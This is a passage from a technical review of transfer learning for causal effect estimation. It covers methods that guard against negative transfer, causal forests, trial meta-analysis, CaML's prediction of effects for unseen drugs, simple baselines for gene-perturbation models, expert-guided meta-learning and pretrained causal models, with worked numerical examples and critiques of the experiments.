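One common scheme gives each candidate a weight proportional to exp(−n × error / β), where n is the number of labelled patients, error is the candidate's average squared error on them, and β controls how fast the weights separate. If β is 2 and two candidates have errors of 0.5 and 1.0, the better candidate gets 73% of the weight with four labels and 99% with 20.

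If the process that causes the disease has changed, however, every source model may be worse than a regression on the target labels alone. Any choice or average of them then produces negative transfer. The algorithm of Kostin and colleagues therefore begins by comparing the candidates with a target-only model:

1. Fit every candidate to the source data, and split the target labels into two halves.
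2. Fit a target-only regression to the first half. Discard each candidate whose predictions for target patients differ from this regression's by a mean square of more than C₁(d + log(1/α))/n. If no candidate survives, use the target-only model.
3. Use the second half to combine the survivors into a weighted average.
4. Discard each survivor whose predictions differ from the average by a mean square of more than C₂(log M + log(1/α))/n, where M now counts only the survivors.
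5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no more candidates drop out, then use the average. If a round would discard all of them, use the candidate closest to the average.

Here α is the accepted probability of failure. The first limit is wide because a regression on d features is uncertain. With 100 features and 500 labels, this limit is about 0.2 if we ignore the constants and α. If 20 candidates remain, the limit in step 4 is about 0.006, so the second half of the labels can separate models that the first half could not.

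### How many labels the method needs

Kostin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the excess risk of the result satisfies

ε ≤ min{ C(d + log(1/α))/n, ε* + Δ_max + 3r }

The first term is the standard guarantee for target-only regression, so the result can be at most a constant factor worse than that. The second is the excess risk of the best candidate plus two penalties, Δ_max and r. Each candidate's margin is its excess risk minus ε*, and Δ_max is the largest margin that the algorithm may fail to detect. The penalty r comes from limited source data. It is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of source cases, and is larger if target patients vary in ways that source patients rarely did.

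When ε* is small and source data are plentiful, the algorithm can detect margins of order

Δ ≳ log M / n

If every inferior candidate has a larger margin, Δ_max is zero and the result is as good as the best candidate. If several candidates are almost equally good, the algorithm doesn't need to identify the best one, as long as a wide margin separates them from the rest.

For example, suppose a hospital records d = 100 features and wants an excess risk of at most ε = 0.05. Ignoring constants, target-only regression needs d/ε labels, or 2,000. In the favourable case, adaptation needs about d labels, or 100, if we also ignore a logarithmic factor. With that factor included, the theorem requires at least about d log d labels, or 460. For an excess risk of 0.01, target-only regression would need 10,000 labels, while adaptation would need the same number as before if the list contained a model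 that good and the margins were wide enough.

The protection against negative transfer is limited. It is measured against the theoretical guarantee for target-only regression, not the error of the actual target-only model, and it doesn't apply below the minimum number of labels. The thresholds also depend on constants that the hospital has to estimate from the same small sample, and if the thresholds are too loose, bad source models will pass.

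### When no method can gain

The lower bounds apply to two candidates whose excess risks differ by Δ, even with unlimited source data. If n is below c/Δ for some constant c, any method that picks one of the two will, for some populations, pick the worse one with a probability that doesn't shrink towards zero. Methods that combine the candidates or ignore them will, for some populations, have an excess risk of at least Δ/8 with similar probability.

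This happens because the labels contain too little evidence. Suppose one candidate is exactly right, the other's excess risk Δ is 0.01, and the outcomes have Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The typical likelihood ratio in favour of the right model is then e^(nΔ/2), which is only 1.3 with n = 50 labels. The hospital can't reliably tell which model is better, although choosing the wrong one adds only 0.01 to the expected squared error.

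The proofs show that the number of labels must grow with 1/Δ. Kostin and colleagues leave open whether it must also grow with log M when there are more candidates.

Large shifts make unstable models easier to reject. In linear models where a shift adds to some of the variables, an unstable model's error grows with the square of the shift's size t, so rejecting it takes about log M / t² labels. A large shift doesn't help to choose among the invariant models, because their errors don't depend on t. In the skin-cancer example, the model that uses only the causes has an error of 1, and the model that also uses the second symptom has an error of 0.5, for any t.

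In a simulation of this example with four or eight target labels, causal knowledge helped most when the shift was medium and there were only four labels. In that case, the algorithm's error was higher than that of the best invariant model, and longer lists increased it further. Eight labels removed much of this difference. When the shift was small, the algorithm did about equally well with every list, because the model with all the features was best. When the shift was large, it found the best invariant model even from the list of all 16 subsets.

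### Tests on machines and cells

None of the real-data experiments involved patients. The first used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a known causal structure that contains a lamp, polarising filters and light sensors. The models had to predict one sensor reading from the others after a sensor's settings were changed. The researchers had 10,000 cases from each of three source environments and tested the models on 6,000 cases from the target. The pooled source model had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The new algorithm had a low error with few labels, and it beat choosing a single winner when more labels were available.

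The second experiment predicted the activity of one gene from nine others in human cells, after researchers had suppressed one of the genes. Invariance tests rejected every feature set, probably because many genes were unrecorded, so the algorithm started with all 512 sets. Kostin and colleagues plot the errors for 5 to 60 target labels but don't discuss them. The test set contained only 62 cells.

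In the third, the models estimated the brightness of the tunnel's lamp from photographs. The candidates were 21 linear models on top of a pretrained image network, trained by ERM, IRM or Group DRO on different combinations of the three source environments. Without target labels, the three methods gave almost the same model, with high error. Choosing a single model produced negative transfer, even though a target-only model was among the options. The new algorithm was the only method using target labels that moved from the best candidate towards the target-only model as labels accumulated. This result is an average over only five runs.

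These experiments support the algorithm's design more than the exact theorem. The researchers computed the weights with the exponential scheme, which achieves the fast rate on average but not always with high probability. They set C₁ and C₂ from an estimate of the noise because this worked best in practice, although it doesn't guarantee the values the theorem requires.

### Correcting both arms of a treatment comparison

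The hospital needs to know the effect of treatment to decide whom to treat. No patient's record contains that effect, so the hospital can't check candidate effect models directly against target labels.

Jocteur, Maume-Deschamps and Ribereau (2026), in *Transfer learning for causal forests*, correct the outcomes first and estimate the effect afterwards. A causal forest averages many decision trees that divide patients into groups with different treatment effects. The method prepares the source data for it as follows:

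1. Fit separate models of the outcome for treated and untreated source patients.
2. Apply each model to the labelled target patients who received the same treatment, and calculate the errors.
3. Fit a model of these errors for each arm. This is the offset, the estimated difference in outcomes between target and source for patients with given features.
4. Add the offset to every source patient's outcome.
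5. Train the causal forest on the corrected source patients and the labelled target patients together.

A second version uses one outcome model and one offset model, with treatment as an additional feature.

Suppose 50% of untreated and 60% of treated patients recover in the source population, compared with 45% and 48% in the target. The offsets are −5 and −12 points, so the corrected effect is 48 − 45, or 3 points. If the hospital had only untreated target patients and applied their −5 offset to both arms, the estimated effect would remain 10 points.

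The method allows the outcome mechanism to change in both arms, as long as the target sample includes treated and untreated patients. It assumes that unconfoundedness holds in both source and target, and that features and treatments have the same distribution in both. A hospital with a different mix of patients would first have to correct for the difference, for example by reweighting.

Jocteur and colleagues prove that, if the error in the offset disappears, the estimated effect converges to the truth as both samples grow. The offset comes from the target labels, so more source patients can't make up for too few target labels.

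Their simulations show how negative transfer can return. In one, with 10,000 source cases and 500 target cases, only two of ten features affected the outcome. The typical error in the estimated effect was 0.35 with target data alone. Using random forests to estimate the offsets reduced the error to 0.12. Using kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth curves, increased it to 0.96 because the method missed part of the relationship between features and outcome.

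Small target samples caused the same problem. The table shows mean squared errors for the version with a separate offset for each arm, using 300 trees. The last column, calculated from the simulation's equations, shows the expected error of using the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated target cases as the estimate for everyone.

| Source cases | Target cases | Offset method | Causal forest, target only | Difference in target averages |
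|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.004 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

With 50 target cases, the offset method did slightly worse than the target-only forest. But the forest was a poor baseline, since its error hardly changed between 50 and 500 cases. The true effect in the target varied only between 0.54 and 1, so a single average described it well. The offset method clearly beat that average only in the first row. A hospital should therefore try the simple difference before it concludes that transfer has helped.

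A further test combined real features from a programme for infants with simulated outcomes. The target group was children whose mothers drank alcohol during pregnancy, and both versions of the method beat the target-only forest. The method has no step that discards a misleading source. Jocteur and colleagues also mention that choosing its settings by cross-validation is difficult because nobody observes the true effects.

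### Anchoring to the placebo arm

Drug companies often have several randomised trials of the same treatment in different countries. Wang, Abdeen and Ayer (2026), in *Transfer Learning for Meta-analysis Under Covariate Shift*, use such trials to estimate effects at a site with a small trial, or with only a placebo group. Despite the title, their model lets outcomes differ between sites even among patients with the same features. For treatment arm a at site c, the average outcome is

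μ_{a,c}(x) = μ_a(x) + δ_{a,c}(x)

The first part is common to all sites. The second is specific to the site and should be simple, for example by depending on only a few features.

If the target has patients in both arms, the method works on each arm separately. It first uses cross-validation to predict the outcomes of held-out target patients with and without each source trial's data, and drops any source whose data raise the prediction error by more than two standard deviations. Then it pools the remaining sources with the target and fits a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. A second lasso uses only target patients to estimate the correction δ. The estimated effect is the difference between the corrected models for the two arms.

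If no source passes the check, the method fits a lasso to the target data alone, which protects against strongly misleading sources. However, the check is lenient, so a slightly harmful source can pass.

When the target has only a placebo group, the method has to assume more. It uses the placebo outcomes to select similar source trials, estimates the drug's effect in those trials, and applies that estimate to the target without correction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this version relies on a working assumption that trials with similar placebo outcomes also have similar effects. Suppose 40% of placebo patients recover in the target and in two source trials, but the drug adds 10 percentage points in one source and 3 in the other. The method would select both sources, but it can't determine from the placebo outcomes which effect applies in the target.

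They tested both versions on simulated data with ten source trials of 2,000 patients each. The target trial had 150 placebo and 100 treated patients. The figures are typical errors in the estimated effect.

| Features | Target trial alone | Transfer using target placebo patients only | Transfer using both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 4.75 | 2.53 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 7.57 | 4.20 | 1.71 |

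Including the 100 treated patients reduced the error by more than half in every row. Adding more placebo patients did not make up for leaving out the treated ones. With 50 features, the placebo-only version had an error of 3.03 with 550 placebo patients, no better than with 150. With ten features, it was slightly less accurate than using the target trial alone, with its treated patients included.

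The comparison with the target-only method probably exaggerates the benefit of transfer. With 50 features, that method's error fell only from 4.75 to 4.57 when the trial grew from 250 to 1,050 patients. The simulated outcomes were linear, so an ordinary regression should have improved much more. The lasso that the transfer method falls back on would have been a fairer baseline.

Wang and colleagues also tested cases that violate the assumption that differences between sites are simple. Transfer with both arms was little affected when the differences depended on every feature but remained linear. When they were fully nonlinear, its error rose from about 0.45 to between 1.9 and 2.5, so it lost much of its advantage over the target-only method, a weak baseline with an error of 4.3 to 4.6.

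### Recombining mechanisms from different sources

All these methods start from models of the whole relationship between features and outcome. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, instead learn separate modules from the sources and combine them into a predictor for the target. This can work even when no source resembles the target as a whole, as in a sequence of steps that each match a different source.

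For example, suppose the dose of a drug determines its level in the blood, and the level determines the patient's response.

| Hospital | Blood level per unit of dose | Response per unit of blood level | Response per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Source 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Target | 2 | 3 | 6 |

A model that predicts response directly from dose learns a slope of 2 from one source and 3 from the other. Neither is close to the correct slope of 6, so Kostin and colleagues' algorithm would discard both sources and use only the target labels. Combining the first step from Source 1 with the second from Source 2 gives the correct slope without any target labels, provided the hospital knows which mechanisms it shares with each source.

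Without that knowledge, a few target labels can help choose the combination. Two steps with two possible sources each give four combinations, and ten such steps give 1,024. If a limit like log M / n applied here too, choosing among 1,024 combinations would take only five times as many labels as choosing among four, because log M rises from 1.4 to 6.9. The margins between combinations would still have to be wide enough.

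Reusing any module causes negative transfer if its source's mechanism differs from the target's. If the second step in the target matched neither source, no combination of the source modules would be right. The hospital could still take the first step from Source 1, but it would have to learn the second from its own patients, measuring both blood levels and responses.

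## Unseen drugs: predicting the effect of an action never taken before

The adaptation methods for a new patient population work best when some patients there have already received the treatment. For a drug that nobody has taken yet, Nilforoshan and colleagues use records of other drugs. Their method, CaML (causal meta-learning), estimates how each past drug affected the people who took it, then trains a single model to predict those effects from a patient's history and a description of the drug. To predict a new drug's effect on a patient, the engine gives the model that patient's history and the new drug's description.

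### One task per drug

CaML treats each drug as a separate task and prepares the data for it as follows:

1. Collect the patients who took the drug and a sample of patients who did not.
2. Estimate the drug's effect on each patient who took it.
3. Attach the same description of the drug, w, to all of these patients.
4. Train the model to predict the estimated effects from w and the patient's features, x.

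For the second step, CaML fits a model μ̂₀ to the outcomes of untreated patients and uses its prediction in place of the outcome that each treated patient would have had without the drug:

τ̃ᵢ = Yᵢ − μ̂₀(Xᵢ)

Statisticians call τ̃ a pseudo-outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients with similar histories took a drug, and μ̂₀ predicts that each had a 0.2% risk of some side effect without it. Five suffer the side effect. Their pseudo-outcomes are 1 − 0.002 = 0.998, and those of the other 995 are −0.002. Neither value is a sensible estimate of the drug's effect on one person, but the average over all 1,000 patients is 0.003, the observed risk of 0.5% minus the expected 0.2%. A model trained on many such noisy targets can therefore learn the average effect for each kind of patient.

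This way of calculating pseudo-outcomes comes from an existing method, the RA-learner. CaML can also use other estimators of a single action's effect, which earlier methods for new actions could not.

The description can take any numerical form. In their main experiment, Nilforoshan and colleagues described drugs using a medical knowledge graph, which links drugs to genes, proteins and other items. An algorithm turned each drug's position in the graph into 256 numbers, so drugs with similar connections have similar descriptions. One neural network encodes the description, another encodes the patient's history, and a third combines the two into a predicted effect.

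### Reptile updates

Ordinary training by ERM takes one step to reduce the error on a batch of patients from one drug, then moves to another drug. CaML instead uses Reptile, an existing meta-learning algorithm. If θ stands for the model's parameters, each round has four steps:

1. Choose a drug and make a copy, θ′, of the current parameters.
2. Improve the copy with k training steps on that drug's patients.
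3. Move the original towards the copy: θ ← θ + γ(θ′ − θ).
4. Go on to the next drug.

If a parameter starts at 1.0 and reaches 1.6 in the copy after ten steps, γ = 0.5 moves the original to 1.3. With k = 1, the procedure is the same as ERM. On the insurance data, Nilforoshan and colleagues tried k = 1, 10 and 50 and fixed γ at 1. In the printed algorithm, this means the copy replaces the original, so the procedure differs from ordinary training only in that the model takes several steps in a row on the same drug.

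CaML has no cases from the new drug to adapt to, so it uses θ unchanged. Nilforoshan and colleagues hypothesized that meta-learning would improve predictions even without this adaptation, then tested the hypothesis.

### Four assumptions

CaML can recover the effect of an unseen drug under these conditions:

- **Valid estimates for past drugs.** Unconfoundedness, consistency and overlap hold for every drug in the training data.
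- **One function for all drugs.** A single function τ(w, x) gives the effect of any drug on any kind of patient.
- **Continuity.** The function has no jumps as the description w changes.
- **Continuous descriptions.** The descriptions follow a continuous distribution.

The second condition is strong because it requires a drug's description to include everything about the drug that influences its effect on patients. Otherwise, two drugs with different effects could have the same description, and the function would give them the same effect. The last two conditions make the smoothness assumption from the background section precise. If descriptions come from a continuous distribution, a long enough list of past drugs will include some close to the new one.

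### What the bound implies about smoothness

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the trained model can be, for new drugs, than the best model of its type. The error is the mean squared difference between predicted and true effects, on a scale where effects run from 0 to 1. The main term that depends on smoothness is

(1 + ε) × √[(32Cβ² + 2(1 + ε)²/m) × log(1/δ) / n]

Here n is the number of past drugs and m the number of patients per drug. β limits how fast the model's predictions can change as the description changes, C depends on how the descriptions are distributed, ε is the largest possible noise in a pseudo-outcome, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The other terms depend on δ, ε, n and how flexible the model is.

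With n = 700, m = 1,000, C = 1, δ = 5% and no noise, the term is 0.37 if β = 1 and 0.037 if β = 0.1. Using 100 times as many patients per drug would hardly change either figure, whereas using four times as many drugs would halve both. A hospital with millions of records on 20 drugs is therefore in a worse position to predict the effect of an unseen drug than the size of its database suggests.

The bound is too loose to use as a guarantee. If effects are changes in probability, a model that completely misses a 1-percentage-point rise in risk has a squared error of only 0.0001, hundreds of times smaller than 0.037. The proof applies only to the ERM version of CaML, not to Reptile, and only to the average over new drugs drawn from the same distribution as the old ones.

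Making the model smoother does not always help either. β describes the functions the model can represent, not the true effects. If drugs with similar descriptions sometimes have very different effects, even the best smooth function has a large error, and the bound only limits how much worse the trained model can be than that function.

### Side effects in 30.6 million patients

The main experiment used American insurance claims from 30.6 million patients and covered 745 single drugs. The outcome was pancytopenia, a shortage of all three types of blood cell, within 90 days of first taking a drug. Pancytopenia is a rare side effect of many common medicines and kills 10% to 20% of the people who develop it. Each patient's history was recorded as 443,940 counts of diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and laboratory results over different periods before the prescription.

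The researchers tested CaML on ten drugs, each with between 261,000 and 816,000 patients, and removed from the training data everyone who had ever taken any of them. For comparison, they trained seven established methods on half of each test drug's patients. They scored CaML and the seven methods on the other half.

The main score, RATE, measures how well a method ranks patients by risk. It is the average effect among the patients with the highest predicted effects minus the average effect among everyone who took the drug, so a random ranking scores zero. A score of 0.48 for the top 0.1% of patients means that the drug appears to raise the risk by 48 percentage points more in that group than among everyone who took it.

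| Method | Outcomes from the test drug | Top 0.1% | Top 0.2% | Top 0.5% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaML | No | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| CaML without meta-learning | No | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| GraphITE, an earlier method for new actions | No | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| RA-learner | Yes | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| T-learner, which subtracts two outcome models | Yes | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

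CaML beat six of the seven methods trained on the test drugs and tied with the RA-learner, although according to the paper's abstract it outperforms strong methods of this kind. CaML led the RA-learner by 0.01 at the top 0.1%, which is no larger than the standard deviation of CaML's score over eight runs, and the RA-learner led by the same amount at the top 1%. The tie is still impressive because the RA-learner had outcomes from at least 130,000 people who took each drug and CaML had none.

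Of the patients CaML ranked in the top 0.1%, 54% developed pancytopenia, and this group included 18% of all cases. If an engine flagged these patients, doctors could choose a different drug for them or test their blood more often.

Removing meta-learning lowered the score at the top 0.1% from 0.48 to 0.39, a drop much larger than the variation between runs.

### What the ranking score leaves untested

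A database of side effects lists all ten test drugs as causes of pancytopenia. The experiment therefore tested whether CaML can find the most vulnerable patients once a harmful drug is in use, not whether it can tell a harmful new drug from a harmless one.

The drug's description may have contributed little to CaML's ranking of patients. The description is the same for everyone who takes a given drug, so it can improve the ranking only by changing which parts of a patient's history matter. A model that ignored the description and ranked patients by their general vulnerability to pancytopenia might also score well. Nilforoshan and colleagues tested CaML without meta-learning and with a different effect estimator, but they did not test it without the description.

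The score also can't reveal confounding, because for treated patients it uses the same formula that produced CaML's training targets. Suppose doctors prescribe a painkiller to patients who are about to start chemotherapy. Their predicted risk of pancytopenia is 2%, based on records that don't yet include the chemotherapy, but 20% of them develop it whether or not they take the painkiller. The pseudo-outcomes then average 18 percentage points, and a model trained on similar drugs learns to predict large effects for such patients. The "true" effect used in the score is calculated the same way and is also 18 points, so the mistaken prediction scores well. An engine that acted on this prediction would deny these patients the painkiller without preventing any cases of pancytopenia.

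Untreated patients have no natural starting date, so the researchers began counting when each control patient received another drug, chosen at random. The estimated effect is therefore the extra risk compared with a random drug, not with taking nothing. Neither comparison includes the new drug's benefit, which a doctor needs to know before deciding whether to prescribe it.

### Pairs of unseen drugs

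Nilforoshan and colleagues also tested five pairs of drugs. Both drugs in each pair were new to CaML, which had trained only on single drugs. They described each pair by adding together the descriptions of its two drugs. CaML scored 0.47 at the top 0.1%, while the RA-learner trained on the pairs themselves scored 0.28.

The pairs had between 5,400 and 42,800 patients, so the RA-learner had far less data than in the first test. Predictions from other drugs are more useful when a new action has some outcomes but not many. The scores were noisy, however, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.07 to 0.08. Meta-learning made little difference, and the version without it scored 0.45.

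Five pairs are too few to show that the method can predict interactions. If two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together, the records of single drugs contain no example of the danger.

### Molecules tested on cancer cells

A second experiment avoided the problem of missing outcomes by using cell lines. Researchers can treat some of a line's identical cells with a small molecule, leave the rest untreated and measure gene activity in both groups, so they observe both potential outcomes for the same kind of cell. The data covered about 10,300 molecules and 99 cancer cell lines. CaML took each molecule's chemical structure as input and predicted how much the molecule changed the activity of the 50 genes that responded most.

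The measure was PEHE, the mean squared difference between predicted and measured effects, so lower is better. The test used 301 molecules and 11 cell lines, none of which appeared in training.

| Method | Error, 50 genes | Error, 20 genes |
|---|---|---|
| CaML | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| CaML without meta-learning | 3.57 | 3.79 |
| GraphITE | 3.58 | 3.82 |
| Mean baseline | 3.78 | 4.11 |
| CaML with a different effect estimator | 4.28 | 4.60 |

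CaML's error was 6% lower than the mean baseline's for 50 genes and 8% lower for 20. Removing meta-learning eliminated only 0.01 of the 0.22-point gain. Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest that meta-learning helps more when each task is large, because the model can then take many steps on one drug without reusing cases. The insurance data had hundreds of thousands of patients for many drugs, whereas a typical molecule in the training data had been tested on about six cell lines.

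The choice of effect estimator mattered far more. With a different estimator, CaML was less accurate than the mean baseline, and its results varied widely between runs. In the insurance experiment, changing the estimator lowered the score only from 0.48 to 0.45.

Every method in this comparison except the mean baseline was a neural network. A linear regression on the molecules' descriptions might have achieved the same 6% improvement, and later work on genes gives reason to suspect it could.

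### Simple baselines for gene perturbations

Biologists face a similar prediction problem with genes. They perturb a gene, by switching it off or turning it up, and measure how the activity of other genes changes. They can't test every gene and combination of genes, so they want to predict the effects of perturbations nobody has tried.

GEARS, a neural network that shares two developers with CaML, uses a graph of relationships between genes for this purpose. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reports that, for genes not perturbed in its training data, it beat other methods, including a baseline that predicts no change. The test used two datasets, with 1,543 and 1,092 perturbations.

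Deep models lost their advantage in later comparisons that used stronger baselines. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep models with deliberately simple methods. Five of the models were foundation models, which learn from large general collections of cell data before anyone applies them to a particular task. None of the seven beat the simple baselines for perturbations of one or two genes. A few months earlier, three Pfizer researchers, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), had found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that their own simple baseline beat the best deep learning methods.

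One of the linear baselines also uses descriptions of the action. As *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* explains, it has the form

X ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

X contains the measured gene activity after each perturbation. G contains a short numerical description of each measured gene, and P contains one for each perturbed gene. The model learns only the weights W and the constants b, so, like CaML, it can predict the effect of an unseen action from the action's description. The comparisons cast doubt on the value of complicated models for this task, but not on the idea of describing actions.

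An even simpler baseline, included in the evaluation framework *Systema*, uses no description of the gene. For every new single-gene perturbation, it predicts the average gene activity of all perturbed cells. On ten datasets, simple averages of this kind performed about as well as the deep models GEARS, CPA and scGPT (a foundation model).

An average can predict well if most perturbations share some effects, such as a general stress response. But it gives the same prediction for every untested gene, so it can't help a researcher choose which one to perturb. Suppose a researcher wants to increase the activity of gene B and can choose between two untested perturbations, both of which also increase the activity of gene A.

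| | Perturbation 1: change in A, B | Perturbation 2: change in A, B | Squared error of each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result | +2, +1 | +2, −1 | |
| Prediction: no change | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5.00 |
| Prediction: average of past changes | +2, 0 | +2, 0 | 1.00 |
| Prediction: model that overestimates A | +3.2, +0.5 | +3.2, −0.5 | 1.69 |

The average has the smallest error but is no better than a coin toss for choosing between the two. The model in the last row has a larger error but leads to the right choice.

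The main disagreement about these results also comes from the choice of metric. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, confirms that many benchmarks found no advantage for foundation models over simple linear ones. It also cites several more recent benchmarking studies that looked for metrics on which foundation models do better. The review treats the question as open and recommends choosing the metric according to the intended use.

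Simple methods have also done well at predicting how an unseen group of cells will respond to a known stimulus. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* compares a calibration method with four deep models on this task. The calibration method did at least as well as the deep models on all four datasets. Because the stimuli were known, these results don't show how well the method would predict the effect of an unseen drug.

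These studies concern genes rather than drugs, and none of them tested CaML, but they show how much a result can depend on the baseline. To predict the effects of a new action, an operator should first try the average effect of past actions and a linear model based on their descriptions.

### A new drug that resembles the wrong ones

Even a well-trained model can fail badly on a drug whose description is misleading. In a hypothetical case, three older arthritis drugs work by slowing cell division, including in the bone marrow, where blood cells form. In patients with weak kidneys, they raise the risk of pancytopenia by about 4 percentage points. A new arthritis drug blocks a signal between immune cells and has no effect on bone marrow. The knowledge graph links it to the same disease and symptoms as the older drugs, so its description is close to theirs.

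CaML would predict an increase of about 4 points for the new drug, but the true increase is zero. If the hospital withholds drugs that raise the risk by more than 1 point, patients with weak kidneys lose a safe treatment. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the older drugs were safe and the new one slowed cell division, the engine would recommend it to the patients it harms.

This conflicts with smoothness. If the descriptions lay on a single scale, with the older drugs at 0.40, 0.45 and 0.55 and the new one at 0.50, the true effect would have to fall from 4 points to zero and rise back to 4 within a tenth of the scale. A smooth model would miss this drop because it averages the effects of nearby drugs. If the new drug had exactly the same description as an older one but a different effect, the assumption of a single function for all drugs would fail, and even a model that allowed sudden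 jumps couldn't predict both effects correctly.

Nilforoshan and colleagues tested whether a classifier could use their descriptions to identify which of 14 broad medical purposes a combination of drugs served. It was right more than 93% of the time. This suggests the descriptions are good in general, but drugs in the same medical group can work in different ways. The experiment's results are averages over ten drugs, which could hide a serious failure on one.

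### Asking an expert which mechanism is closer

Similar problems arise when the tasks are diseases. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes have overlapping symptoms, but in type 1 the body has trouble producing insulin and in type 2 it has trouble responding to it. In *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026) propose describing each task by its causal mechanism and asking an expert where a new task belongs. Their method predicts who will develop a disease, not the effect of a drug, and it still uses some data from the new task.

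Standard Bayesian meta-learning gives every task the same starting point. If φ_t stands for the parameters of the model for task t, it assumes

φ_t ~ N(θ, σ²I)

so each task's parameters vary around a common centre θ. Mäkinen and colleagues move the centre according to the task's causal embedding z_t, a short list of numbers that summarises its mechanism:

φ_t ~ N(θ + W z_t, σ²I)

The method learns the matrix W from the source tasks. W converts differences in mechanism into differences in the model's parameters, so tasks with similar mechanisms start from similar models.

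The embedding of the new task is unknown, so the method estimates it from an expert's answers to a series of questions. Each one asks which of two known tasks, i or j, is more similar to the new one. If z′ is the new task's embedding, the probability of answering i is

Φ(τ × (‖z′ − z_j‖ − ‖z′ − z_i‖))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ‖·‖ denotes distance, and τ measures the expert's reliability. With τ = 1, an expert picks i 98% of the time if the new task is 2 units closer to i than to j, but only 69% of the time if it is half a unit closer. The method chooses the questions whose answers it expects to be most informative, 20 by default, and estimates z′ from the replies. It then fits the model to whatever data the new task has, starting from θ + W z′.

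### When the expert's answers help

Mäkinen and colleagues prove that their starting point leads to no more negative transfer than the common one if

ε_expert + ε_causal ≤ C × ε_OOD

ε_expert is the error in the embedding that comes from the expert's answers, ε_causal is the error from estimating causal mechanisms, and ε_OOD is the new task's distance from the average source task. C is a constant below 1. If C is 0.5 and the new task is 4 units from the average, the two errors together can be as large as 2 units. If the new task is only 0.2 units away, they can't exceed 0.1. Expert advice is therefore most useful for unusual tasks, and for an ordinary one it may do harm.

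The theorem compares two ways of transferring knowledge but doesn't guarantee that either is better than ignoring the source tasks. It also assumes that the best parameters for the new task are exactly θ + W z′ for the true embedding, so a good embedding leads to a good model by assumption.

In simulations, models that started from the common centre became less accurate as the new task moved away from the old ones. Embeddings from a simulated expert kept accuracy nearly as high as causal embeddings that needed no expert. The simulated effects were a linear function of the embeddings plus a little noise, which is close to the form the method assumes.

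The test on real data used records of 220,571 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The source tasks were nine heart, metabolic and lung conditions. The four targets were heart attack, asthma, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) and transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply). With embeddings from invariant causal prediction and a simulated expert, the method improved predictions for the two lung diseases, but it did not prevent negative transfer for heart attacks.

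| Method | AUC for heart attack |
|---|---|
| No transfer | 0.704 |
| Standard meta-learning, three methods | 0.695 to 0.701 |
| Simulated expert, invariant causal prediction | 0.693 |
| Simulated expert, Mendelian randomisation | 0.677 |
| Reference embedding, invariant causal prediction | 0.714 |
| Reference embedding, Mendelian randomisation | 0.711 |

Mendelian randomisation estimates causal effects by using inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment. The reference embeddings came directly from a larger dataset that included the target diseases, not from the simulated expert's answers. Using them gave slightly better results than a model without transfer, so they contained useful information that the expert's answers did not convey. Some differences between methods are small compared with the variation over ten runs (standard deviations of up to 0.015).

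The questions were answered by a simulated expert using the same larger dataset, rather than by a real doctor, who might know more or less than the dataset shows about how two diseases are related. The embeddings based on invariant causal prediction may also be less causal than their name suggests. Mäkinen and colleagues created two environments by splitting the population at random. The two halves differ only by chance, so nearly every set of predictors will pass an invariance test, whether or not it contains causes.

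Nobody has yet combined this approach with CaML, but the arthritis example suggests how it might help. Before any patient took the new drug, a pharmacologist could say whether it works more like the older arthritis drugs or like a cancer drug that blocks immune signals. A model that compared drugs by mechanism instead of medical use would then predict a much smaller risk to the bone marrow. This requires at least one earlier drug with a similar mechanism. If the drug is the first of its kind, the pharmacologist can only name the closest existing drug, and the hospital would need outcomes from its first patients to check the prediction.

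## Pretrained causal models: estimating effects on a new dataset without training

CaML learned from one collection of insurance claims, so a retailer or a lender would have to train a new version on its own records. Pretrained causal models, also called causal foundation models, avoid this step. Their developers train a neural network once, on many datasets with simulated actions and known effects. A user then gives the network a new dataset of features, actions and outcomes, and it estimates the effects of those actions within seconds, without changing its parameters.

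These networks are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022. A PFN is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, but its input is a table instead of text. It takes all the rows of a dataset as context and predicts a missing value in another row, the query. The best-known PFN, TabPFN, predicts ordinary outcomes, while the causal versions predict the outcome under an action the user specifies.

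### One synthetic training task

Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, build each training task for their model as follows:

1. Take a table from a library of 337 public datasets, or generate an artificial one.
2. Choose some columns as features. Relabel two others as μ₀ and μ₁, the average outcomes without and with the action.
3. Add noise to these averages (in some tasks) to get each row's two potential outcomes.
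4. Draw a random function of the features, convert its value into a probability between 0 and 1, and use this probability to decide which rows receive the action.
5. Show the network each row's features, action and resulting outcome, and hide the other potential outcome.
6. Ask for the average outcome of a case with features x under action t, and adjust the network according to how much probability it gave to the true value, μ_t(x).

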